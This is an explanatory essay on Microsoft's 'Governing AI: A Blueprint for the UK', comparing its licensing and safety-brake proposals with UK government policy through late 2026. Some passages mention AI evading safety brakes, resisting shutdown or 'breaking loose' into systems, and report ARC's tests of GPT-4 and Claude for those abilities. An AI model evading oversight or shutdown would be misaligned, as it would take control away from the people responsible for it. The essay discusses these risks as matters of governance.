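# Microsoft's "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK"

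## What the document is and where it came from

In February 2024, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK*, a 60-page document on the uses of artificial intelligence and the rules that should govern it. Clare Barclay, chief executive of Microsoft UK, wrote the foreword. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the chapter on governance, which sets out a five-point plan for regulating AI. The plan's two most demanding proposals are licences for the most powerful AI models and compulsory "safety brakes" for AI that runs systems such as the electricity grid.

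The document is mostly a brochure, and the plan takes up little of it. Smith's chapter occupies twelve pages near the end, and the five points fill five of them. The chapter follows eight pages explaining AI, sixteen on its uses and sixteen on Microsoft's own practices and investments. The pages on uses are largely a showcase. They describe how Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge prepares radiotherapy scans with software that grew out of Microsoft research and how cameras count puffins on the Isle of May, and they cite PwC's forecast that AI will make UK GDP 10.3% higher in 2030. The pages on Microsoft cover its ethical principles, its internal reviews of sensitive projects, its offer to defend customers whom copyright holders sue over Copilot's output, and its staffing (nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time). In the foreword, Barclay hopes for international "rules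 of the road" but does not mention licences or brakes.

### Three terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from a very broad body of data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind much of Microsoft's software, is the usual example. Older machine learning programs were narrower; for example, one trained on pictures labelled "cat" or "not cat" could only recognise cats. A foundation model can summarise a report, correct computer code or describe a sunrise. This breadth makes it hard to regulate, because its developer cannot know in advance everything that customers will do with it. Smith wants special rules only for the few most capable models, which he calls "highly capable foundation models". Later writers mostly call them "frontier models".

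The technology stack is the set of layers that make up an AI service. From top to bottom, the five layers in Microsoft's diagram are applications, which are the programs people use; the interfaces (APIs) through which applications send requests to a model; the models; software that speeds up building and running the models; and datacentres full of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. For legal purposes, Smith groups these into applications, models and datacentres. When an office worker asks Copilot for a set of slides, the application passes the request to a model such as GPT-4, which runs on GPUs in a datacentre. Microsoft sells something at every level: the Copilot products, access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and the computing power underneath.

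Critical infrastructure means the systems daily life depends on, such as electricity, water and transport. Smith lets government decide which AI systems controlling them would need brakes. Microsoft confusingly uses the same phrase in an earlier chapter to promote its own cloud as "the critical infrastructure behind AI", but the brakes proposal does not depend on that claim.

### The five points

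In Smith's order, the plan is to:

1. build on the AI safety frameworks that governments have already produced;
2. require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure;
3. write law that follows the layers of the technology stack, with licences for highly capable foundation models;
4. promote transparency, and widen access to AI for academics and non-profit organisations;
5. set up public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems it brings.

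Point 1 refers mainly to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Congress requested the framework, and NIST finished it in January 2023 after a year and a half of work. An organisation that adopts it assigns responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), works out where they arise ("map"), tests for them ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). Smith commits Microsoft to following the framework, along with relevant international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. He asks the UK government for little here beyond keeping such frameworks compatible across borders.

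In point 4, Microsoft promises a yearly public report on how it governs its AI. It was still publishing one in 2026, and *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) covers that year's edition. Smith also sees a benefit in requiring labels on AI-generated audio and video, mainly because he worries about fake footage of politicians. The labels would be based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to an image or video, showing who made it, when, how, and whether AI was involved. This works better for confirming the origin of honest material than for catching forgeries, since a forger can choose a tool that attaches no record. Smith also warns that science will suffer unless universities get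 far more computing power, but he names no sum or public programme.

Point 5 is the vaguest. Smith wants governments, companies and charities to develop defensive AI against hostile users, protect democracy, spread AI skills and help the environment, but he names no institution, budget or deadline. The next two pages, on elections, are the closest to a worked example. Microsoft offers candidates a tool for signing their media with C2PA records, gives campaigns a team to advise them on cybersecurity, and promises election authorities quick access to its security staff.

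### Earlier editions

Little of this was new in 2024. The plan first appeared on 25 May 2023 in Smith's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). Smith presented it in Washington that day, as GeekWire reported in *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, and wrote it partly in response to a White House request for safety commitments from AI companies. On 29 June, he gave a speech in Brussels and published a European version, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023). An Indian edition with the same five points was out by 24 August, when OnMSFT reported it in *Microsoft unveils blueprint for responsible AI governance in India* (2023).

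The UK chapter is adapted from the European one, often word for word. Many of the changes are substitutions. Smith had presented the EU's AI Act, then still in negotiation, as the framework for Europe to build on. For the UK, he replaces it with the government's March 2023 white paper on regulating AI through existing regulators, and calls its principles "a durable foundation". Europe's "early start towards AI regulation" becomes the UK's "early start towards AI governance", and an "effective legal framework" becomes an "effective governance framework". The example of a flight from Brussels to New York, which illustrates the value of common safety standards, now starts in London. The change from "regulation" to "governance" looks deliberate, since the UK government was not preparing an AI Act of its own.

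Smith added only a short passage on policy. He welcomes the government's plan to have sector regulators apply existing law to AI applications, then adds that models and datacentres need attention too. This is the only place he addresses the gap between the government's plan and his own, and he does so politely enough that a reader could miss the disagreement. The other additions are the election commitments, a summary of Microsoft's UK investment and the British examples.

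The UK edition's omissions matter more. In May 2023 Smith wanted a new government agency to administer the rules for highly capable models, and he wanted governments to use their purchasing rules to spread the NIST framework. The European version kept a purchasing proposal but dropped the agency, and the UK edition has neither. The May text also called for "new regulations and licensing" for these models. The European and UK versions have only "new regulations" at the same point, and mention licences in a diagram and other passages. The UK edition therefore proposes a licensing scheme with no British authority to issue the licences, although Smith had called for such an authority in London in June 2023.

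### The date

Microsoft launched *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK* in February 2024. The PDF has no publication date, and writers usually misdate it to 2023, before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Microsoft's UK news site lists the launch announcement under February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The announcement opens with the words "Today we launch" and gives the summit's date as November 2023. The exact day of the launch is unclear, but it was probably before 28 February. That is the date of the first of the three posts listed for the month, and the announcement is the last, on a site that normally puts its newest posts first.

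The confusion is understandable because Microsoft assembled the document from passages written at different times. The pages on its safety commitments describe the UK's global AI summit as past and express support for the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models and later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The election pages treat 2024 as the current year. Yet under point 1, Smith looks forward to the "upcoming Global AI Summit hosted by the UK". Under point 3, a large display quotation has Microsoft promising to test its systems "even before the AI Act is implemented". That sentence comes from the European chapter, and someone cut it from the UK text but left it in the page design.

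Microsoft most likely adapted the European chapter in the summer or autumn of 2023, before the summit, and then updated it unevenly over the winter. The finished document dates from 30 November 2023 or later, because it summarises an investment that Microsoft announced that day. It may have been complete before 6 February 2024, the date on the government's response to its white paper consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Smith discusses the white paper but not the response, though this is weak evidence because the document was edited so loosely.

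The document came out in February 2024, three months after the summit, and so cannot have shaped it, but Smith had already presented his ideas in London. Frank-Keyes's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI tech to ensure safety*, published on 7 June 2023, reported a speech Smith had given the day before to techUK, the technology industry's trade association. According to Microsoft's own account, *'Eyes wide open'*, he went through the same five points there, at a conference where the technology minister, Paul Scully, also spoke. Later that month Smith told an audience at Chatham House, the foreign-affairs institute, "Let's get the companies under control", which City AM used in its headline, *'Get the companies under control!'* None of this shows that ministers used his proposals.

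### The investment

In November 2023, Microsoft announced that it would spend £2.5 billion on UK datacentres for AI over three years, an announcement the blueprint repeats over two pages. The company called it the largest single investment in its 40 years in the country. It planned to bring more than 20,000 of the most advanced GPUs to the UK by 2026 and more than double its datacentre footprint, with sites in London and Wales and possibly later in northern England. Researchers at universities including Cambridge, Oxford and Imperial College would get priority access to some of the GPUs. Microsoft also promised to train one million people in AI skills, describing the cost only as "multi-million-pound".

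Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, welcomed Microsoft's investment as "a huge vote of confidence" in the UK's technology sector, in a statement that TechRepublic quoted in *Microsoft Bets Big on UK AI with $3.2bn Investment*. The business advisers Trachet called it a "significant step" in Professional Paraplanner's *Roadmap needed of UK's AI ambitions* (2023), but urged legislators to deal with the risks of AI and draw up a plan for the sector.

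Microsoft reprinted the investment figures in the blueprint, so the same readers saw a large investment and a request for regulation. Press coverage also combined the two. ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"* listed the spending, the GPUs and the training target before the five points, and it mentioned safety brakes but not licences. Later in 2024, Microsoft published another paper, with seven recommendations to the next UK government on using AI responsibly in public services. In a 2025 interview with UKTN, Microsoft UK's chief executive cited the £2.5 billion again and gave 2025 as the deadline for training the million people, a date that the blueprint does not contain.

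## Microsoft's case for licences and safety brakes

Smith starts from accountability, which he calls the bedrock of the six ethical principles Microsoft adopted for AI in 2018. He argues that people must keep effective oversight of machines, and that those who design and run the machines must answer to everyone else. He adds that in a democracy no person, government, company or product is above the law. In the UK edition, he concludes that the makers and operators of AI can be accountable only if the law governs what they decide and do, so a company's own promises are not enough. As a warning, he cites social media, which commentators praised during the Arab Spring for spreading democracy but which had become a weapon against it five years later.

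This shows that AI needs law, but not that it needs licences, because ordinary liability, where a company pays for harm after the event, would also make developers answer to the law. Microsoft made the case for checking models in advance in its May 2023 paper, based on what developers had seen as they built larger models. Some new abilities surprised them, with no sign of these in smaller versions. Even after rigorous testing, Microsoft had sometimes found the limits of a model only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. Smith credited the leading American developers with high safety standards, but they had set those standards themselves. He expected others to underestimate the dangers or to use AI as a weapon.

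He also argues that each duty should fall on the organisation that makes the relevant decision, because it best understands the risk, so he wants the law to follow the technology stack.

### Licences, layer by layer

For applications, Smith mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if software makes the decision. But regulators lack expertise at this layer. In Smith's American examples, the Food and Drug Administration will need people who can judge the use of AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration will need people who can judge its use in aircraft design.

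"Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK" proposes new law for highly capable foundation models. A model would first have to meet safety and security requirements. The authorities would then license its deployment only for permitted uses and in a licensed datacentre, and monitoring would continue after release. The UK edition sets all of this out in one box of a diagram, which does not specify who would do the monitoring.

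Datacentre operators would need their own licence before anyone could train or run such a model on their machines. The licence would depend on their security, their compliance with export controls (government limits on sending sensitive technology abroad) and their protocols for keeping humans in control of autonomous systems that manage critical infrastructure.

Smith includes datacentres because they make the rules enforceable. A trained model is a set of numbers, called "weights", and Smith says in the May 2023 paper that moving these across borders is "trivial". The equipment that produces them is much harder to hide. The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI near Des Moines, Iowa, had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Running a finished model also takes large datacentres, but Smith acknowledges that these can be less specialised, so regulating datacentres gives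 more control over training than over use.

### Who would need a licence, and on what terms

The UK edition limits the scheme to "a defined class" of models but doesn't say which models belong to it. Microsoft's May 2023 paper offers two ways to define the class. One is the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to ability, and likely to become a worse one as algorithms improve. The other is what the model can do in areas that matter for safety and security. Smith thinks this definition would last longer but be much harder to specify. He suggests starting with a computing threshold and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order", but doesn't give a figure for the computing threshold or list the capabilities that would count.

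Under the licence described in the same paper, a developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release, with several checkpoints along the way. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage it. After release, the developer would have to keep checking that the safeguards worked.

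Smith gives the licensing regime three aims. It should ensure that companies develop and deploy these models safely and securely. It should keep information flowing steadily between licensees and their regulator, so that both can act quickly on important developments. It should also give countries a basis for cooperation, since one country's rules cannot contain a model that is so easy to copy. Smith was endorsing a call for licensing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made to Congress the previous week.

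### KY3C

Banks have to "know their customer" by checking a client's identity, judging how risky the client is and watching for suspicious transactions. Smith extends this duty to AI under the name KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. The UK edition introduces the term in one sentence, and the detail is in the May 2023 paper.

The duty to know one's cloud would require developers of powerful models to use licensed datacentres. They could choose between several suppliers or qualify for a licence themselves. The duty to know one's customers would, in cases such as sensitive uses, fall on whichever company deals with the customer directly, whether it built the model, sells the application or runs the cloud. Smith also suggests that datacentre operators might report any customer whose computing use looks like a large training run, to help a regulator find developers that had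 not applied for a licence. He leaves open who should collect and keep the customer data.

The first two duties are checks that companies make on each other and on their users. The third, knowing one's content, is the labelling of AI-made audio and video from point 4 of the plan. The three share an abbreviation, but a government could adopt any one of them without the others.

In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) formally committed to supporting a licensing regime and wider know-your-customer duties.

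### The safety-brake proposal

Smith compares safety brakes for AI to the brakes on lifts. People thought the American inventor Elisha Otis's lifts were too dangerous to ride in, so at the New York World's Fair in 1854 he cut the cable of one above a watching crowd, and a brake caught the car. Smith tells this story in the May 2023 paper and argues that governments and inventors have usually made new technology safe in this way, as with circuit breakers in houses and emergency brakes on school buses. In an interview reported by Pitchers (2023), in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, he rejected the idea that AI might wipe out humanity but still called for brakes to keep it under human control.

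The proposal has four steps:

1. The government defines which AI systems controlling critical infrastructure are high-risk and need brakes.
2. New law requires brakes in the design of those systems.
3. The government obliges operators to test the systems regularly.
4. The systems run only in licensed AI datacentres, which provide a second layer of protection.

For the first step, Microsoft's May 2023 paper suggests four criteria as a starting point: the system makes decisions that affect a large network, handles physical inputs and outputs, works at least partly on its own, and could cause large-scale harm. An electricity company's customer-service chatbot would not qualify, even though the company runs critical infrastructure.

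Smith is less consistent about the second step. In the UK edition he puts the duty to build brakes on operators, as he does in the summary of the May paper, but in the detailed version he puts it on developers. The difference matters when a water company buys its AI from a supplier. He says the brakes must enable the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

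The tests in the third step would examine the system in the setting where it will be used, because testing the underlying model alone would miss much of the risk. Smith wants it to be "provable" that humans can stay in control at all times. That is a very high standard, since he also says that the makers of this software cannot fully predict its abilities, and he does not suggest how anyone would meet it.

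The fourth step links the brakes to the licensing scheme. If the brake in the application fails, the datacentre operator should be able to step in separately. Smith adds that the operator does not have to be a giant cloud company such as Microsoft, because an infrastructure company could build its own datacentre and apply for a licence.

Smith also raises the objection that a sufficiently capable AI might override its brakes, or predict how people would respond and work around them. He answered in May 2023 that the Alignment Research Center had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and resist being shut down, and had found them not capable enough. This finding covered only two models of that time. Smith did not treat it as permanent, and used it to argue for continued testing and for regulating the most capable models. On this reasoning, the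 brakes depend on the licences, because a government would learn through pre-release testing that a model could get round a brake. The UK edition leaves out both the objection and the answer.

### An illustration: balancing the electricity grid

Suppose the company running Britain's electricity grid uses an AI system, built on a frontier model, to match supply with demand from minute to minute. The system forecasts demand and sends instructions to power stations and batteries to produce more or less.

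Under the licensing scheme, the developer would have notified a regulator before training the model and passed the required tests before releasing it. The licence would have to permit grid control. The datacentre would have its own licence, and its operator might have to verify who was using the model and for what. The grid company would still be bound by existing electricity law.

Under the brakes scheme, ministers would classify the system as high-risk because it meets all four criteria. The system might have a brake that blocks any instruction likely to push the grid outside safe limits and returns control to engineers. If the brake failed, the datacentre operator could disconnect the model. The grid company would test its brake regularly.

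The two schemes cover different things. A narrow program written only to balance the grid would need brakes and a licensed datacentre, but its developer would not need a model licence. A frontier model that the grid company used only to draft emails would need a licence but no brakes.

The grid company could not tell from the May 2023 paper exactly what the law would require. Smith does not specify how capable a model must be to need a licence, which British body would grant or revoke it, or what the penalty would be for operating without one. He also does not specify what should trigger a brake, whether a person or the software should apply it, or who decides if the grid company and the datacentre operator disagree. The comparison with lifts is also inexact, because a stopped lift is safe but a grid still needs balancing after its AI has stopped. How well the brake protects the grid therefore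 depends on what takes over.

### The international code

In Microsoft's UK edition, Smith proposes that the G7 countries agree a voluntary code without waiting for national laws. Its key elements would include safety brakes, licences for highly capable models and duties on datacentres. The talks would run through the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in May 2023, and would also include India and Indonesia. Governments could choose whether to sign, but those that did would agree to build the code into their national systems, where it could become binding on companies.

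The code would also provide for mutual recognition, so that a system certified as safe in one country would count as safe in another. Smith cites the precedent of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose common standards let an aircraft fly between countries without a refit. He does not settle who would certify AI systems. In one place he writes of systems "certified as safe", and in another of developers who "attest" to the safety of their own systems against international standards. A country has much less reason to accept a foreign developer's own declaration than an independent inspection carried out abroad.

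He suggests that the world may need additional international regulators, modelled on ICAO, for high-risk systems. The regulators would cover AI in critical infrastructure and AI that could seriously violate fundamental rights. He does not specify what powers they would have.

### What Microsoft told the Bletchley summit

Microsoft had already proposed licensing to the UK government directly. Before the summit in November 2023, ministers asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Microsoft answered on 27 October in a blog post, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023).

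Microsoft (2023) supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for highly capable frontier models. The company argued that regulators could use it to assess and improve how developers find and manage risks, and to exchange test results reliably. Microsoft had the same information-sharing aim in its May 2023 paper, and was now making the case to the UK as host of an international summit.

Microsoft also described a private form of pre-release approval, the Deployment Safety Board it had run jointly with OpenAI since 2021. The board reviewed models that crossed agreed capability thresholds, including GPT-4, before their release. It shows that companies can run such reviews, but its members came from the two companies with most to gain from releasing the models, which is the weakness Smith identifies when he discusses accountability.

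The UK edition is vaguer about who should be in charge than Smith was in Washington at about the same time. In September 2023 he told the US Senate that Microsoft supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023). The framework included licences under an independent oversight body.

### Smith's proposals in October 2026

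Smith kept making the case in simpler terms. In a February 2024 interview shown in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), he asked why the world's most powerful technology should not have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* reported a similar interview, in which he repeated the milk comparison and called for a way to slow AI down or turn it off. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 he was also criticising Washington for regulating AI without clear or complete rules.

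Smith again compared the regulation of AI with that of milk in his fullest recent statement, an interview for the BBC's *Big Boss Interview* podcast released on 11 October 2026. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the presenter, Will Bain. Constantin (2026) reports in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* that Smith called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough, and proposed three measures.

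The first is an emergency brake on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. The company running the model and the cloud infrastructure it runs on should each have one. This extends the two-layer design of 2023 to autonomous devices, including those outside critical infrastructure.

The second is a legal duty to report incidents. If an AI agent "breaks loose" and gets into someone's computer systems, the victim should be told, as already happens after a data breach. This is the newest of the three because in 2023 Smith wanted licensees to share information with their regulator, and datacentre operators to exchange intelligence about threats, but did not propose a duty to inform victims.

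The third, which Smith called the biggest and most important, is whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release. Constantin's summary lists sign-off among the things Smith wants, but the article itself presents it more cautiously, as a question. Smith's comparison with milk and passenger aircraft, which governments already inspect and certify, suggests that he favours it. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* had already quoted his view in June 2023 that a powerful model would probably have to pass a safety review before deployment, like an aeroplane or a bus, and should then get a licence. Sign-off alone would be a lighter requirement than the licence he described in 2023, because it is a single decision before release, while the licence began with notice of training and carried duties for as long as the model was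 in use.

Smith also said that the UK should lead because AISI has the strongest technical ability in the world to test AI models. He thought it helped that the US government sees the UK differently from the EU. His remarks suggest that AISI could help run the scheme in Britain, but it is not a regulator, so it would need new legal powers before it could refuse to approve a model.

### The Paris Call

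On 9 November 2026, four weeks after the interview came out, Microsoft signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety by governments and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI signed too. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six countries but not the UK. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, includes nine countries, among them the UK.

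Developers who sign the Paris commitment promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. In one respect this goes further than Smith's brakes, which apply only once a system is controlling infrastructure or, since October, autonomous devices. The commitment does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because the developer does not control them.

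The other commitments are weaker than what Smith had asked for. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas under government sign-off they could not release a frontier model without it. Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents between companies and governments, but they do not promise to tell the victims. They do commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The declaration has no licensing scheme, penalties or deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Microsoft signed this further voluntary pledge a month after its president called such pledges insufficient. The two are compatible if the pledge is a step towards law,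 as Smith presented the voluntary G7 code in the blueprint.

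## The UK government's case for regulating uses first

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its white paper on 29 March 2023, two months before Smith first presented his plan in Washington. One of its headings, "Regulating the use – not the technology", sums up the approach. A chatbot that summarises articles and one that gives medical advice may run on the same foundation model, but a mistake in the medical advice can injure someone. The department therefore wanted health regulators to supervise the medical advice, and proposed no special rules for the model.

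### Principles without a statute

The department asked regulators to follow five principles:

1. Safety, security and robustness: AI should work reliably throughout its life, and the organisations behind it should keep checking for risks.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk justifies it, how the system reaches decisions.
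3. Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
4. Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from development to use.
5. Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, would apply them with the powers they already had. The department expected to add a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if regulators applied the principles effectively without it. Even under that duty, a regulator could decide that a principle required nothing in its sector.

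One of the white paper's fictional examples is a recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. Equality and data protection law already applied to the company. Under the new framework, the regulators responsible for equality, data protection and employment agencies could issue joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to look for bias and how to handle complaints. This guidance would clarify the company's duties without adding new ones.

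A team inside government would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new ones and look for gaps between regulators. It would also cover unlikely but catastrophic risks, such as those from AI more capable than people. The department ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the existing regulators.

### The strongest version of the argument

The department's main reason was that risk depends on context. A regulator that knows hospitals can compare the mistakes of a triage program with the harm patients suffer while they wait for a doctor. An official who licenses the underlying model cannot make that comparison, because the model may be used in a hospital, a bank or a video game. The regulators consulted for the white paper wanted risk assessments to include the harm from failing to use AI as well as the harm from using it.

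Early law might also become outdated quickly. In 2023 researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. For this reason, the department avoided a rigid legal definition of AI and described it by two traits instead. AI learns from data in ways that can be hard to explain, and it can act without constant human control. Smith's trouble in defining a "highly capable" model supports the department's approach, since he expected his first test, computing power, to need replacing soon. Some of this uncertainty remains. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

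The third reason was cost. Most digital technology companies in Britain employ fewer than 50 people, and the department feared that complicated rules would drive small firms out of the market. It also thought that giving foundation-model developers too much responsibility for what their customers did "would hamper innovation".

Regulating uses first can still mean strict regulation. The department acknowledged that self-driving vehicles had exposed a gap that regulators could not close alone, because British road safety relied on licensing human drivers. Parliament filled the gap with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. Smith wants similar advance approval for AI models, but inspectors can test a car against a known task, while nobody can list all the tasks of a foundation model. On this view, Parliament should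 wait until it can see from a use what the law needs to prevent, then pass a precise law.

Two parliamentary committees gave the approach some support in 2024. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety and should pay more attention to opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed regulation by sector in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that fell short.

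The argument is weakest where the user of an AI system cannot prevent the harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulators, three years after the department had promised to improve coordination. Regulating uses also does little about a model that causes harm during training or testing, before it has any customers.

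### How far the blueprint aligns

In the UK edition, Microsoft promises to show how its plan "aligns with the UK approach to date". The plan does align on AI applications, which Smith would also leave to sector regulators and existing law. Both Smith and the government favour technical standards that work across borders. The department allowed for product labels as one way to make AI transparent. Smith goes further and suggests that the law should require labels on AI-made audio and video.

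The department and Smith partly agree on safety brakes. The department said it would be disproportionate to classify every use of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, citing software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery. Smith would not require a brake on such software either, because it doesn't control anything. But for a system that runs the electricity grid, Smith wants legislation to require a brake, while the department would have left the decision to the energy regulator.

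The department and Smith disagree more about models, despite starting from almost the same premise. The department wanted legal responsibility to fall on whoever could best identify and reduce a risk, and Smith wants it to fall on those closest to the relevant decision. The department worried that developers would be held responsible for uses that other companies had chosen, and it thought it "too soon" to settle liability. Smith would give developers duties for the decisions they do control, such as how to test a model and whether to release it. Microsoft rightly credits the white paper with acknowledging how hard the layers of AI are to regulate. The department responded by continuing to monitor foundation models, whereas Smith proposes licensing the most capable ones.

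The department proposed no duties for datacentres and treated access to computing power as outside its framework. Its opposition to a new regulator may also explain why the UK edition does not name a licensing authority.

Smith accepts the government's system for regulating applications and adds a second one, which would regulate the technology itself through new statutes. "Aligns" therefore overstates how closely his plan as a whole matches the government's. His other claim, that he is building on the UK framework, is fairer, because a country could run both systems. ITPro stated the disagreement more plainly than Microsoft had, writing in a headline that UK regulation "needs fixing".

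### The Bletchley summit

The government's emphasis changed during 2023. At a UK Parliament hearing, the chair of a Lords committee suggested to the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, that the white paper had focused on opportunity, but that attention had moved to safety and risk once ministers set up a taskforce on advanced AI.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, explained on 26 October 2023 why this did not mean a new law. He said the UK would not rush to regulate, because he believed in encouraging innovation on principle and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said the government first needed its own experts to test the models, since companies should not be left to assess their own work. Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons.

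At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the UK, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. Leading developers had published safety policies for the summit, covering matters such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. These policies created no duties, because companies were describing their existing practices and could change them later.

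Sunak also announced AISI, which grew out of the taskforce. Developers agreed to let governments test their most powerful models, including before release. This required no Act of Parliament and gave the UK technical knowledge that a conventional regulator would have taken years to acquire. But AISI could not compel a company to hand over a model.

The first difficulty appeared within seven months, when the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs considered refusing access a breach of the summit agreement and asked the next government to name any company that had done so. Access has remained voluntary, and in October 2026 AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

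### The February 2024 response

In its response to the white paper consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the principles and the reliance on sector regulators. It gave regulators £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI and asked some of them to publish their plans by 30 April. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "all supported the UK's approach".

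The foreword's account of Microsoft was accurate but incomplete. The company had praised the principles, but it had also told the government three months earlier that it wanted a licensing regime. A reader of the foreword would think Microsoft was content with what the government was already doing.

The response nevertheless brought the government closer to Microsoft. Ministers now made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing "highly capable general-purpose AI", a class that closely resembles Smith's highly capable foundation models. Their reason was similar to Microsoft's, which was that developers should be accountable for making their systems safe enough. Ministers accepted that a framework based on context was particularly hard to apply to systems that could be used for almost any purpose, and that every country would eventually need legislation.

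The department declined to set a date for legislation, writing that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It did not define what evidence would give it that confidence, so nobody could later show that the condition had been met.

### Labour's delayed bill

Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech in July repeated the aim but included no AI bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body. AISI is still part of the science department, and the agreements are still voluntary.

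A member of the House of Lords complained in a debate on 4 June 2026 that the government was legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker blamed a fear of harming growth and the example of Europe, where the speaker thought regulation had damaged innovation. Andy Burnham became prime minister the following month. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October his government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go, or even which risks they should cover.

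The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 12 October 2026, the day after the BBC released Smith's interview, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore using the bill and the wider regime to protect these services from AI "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

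This is the closest the government has come to the safety brakes Smith proposes. Both proposals concern AI that could disrupt a hospital or a water supply, and both would probably place duties on the organisation running the service. It also fits the 2023 approach, because it starts from a use and relies on existing regulators. But cyber security rules are mainly meant to keep attackers out, while a safety brake has to work when the operator's own AI goes wrong, which needs different engineering and tests.

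The Cabinet Office promised only to explore the idea and to work out the details with MPs, technical experts and operators. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but announced no penalty for those who ignored him.

### The committee's ten gaps

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They concluded that AISI's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps and recommended how to close each one.

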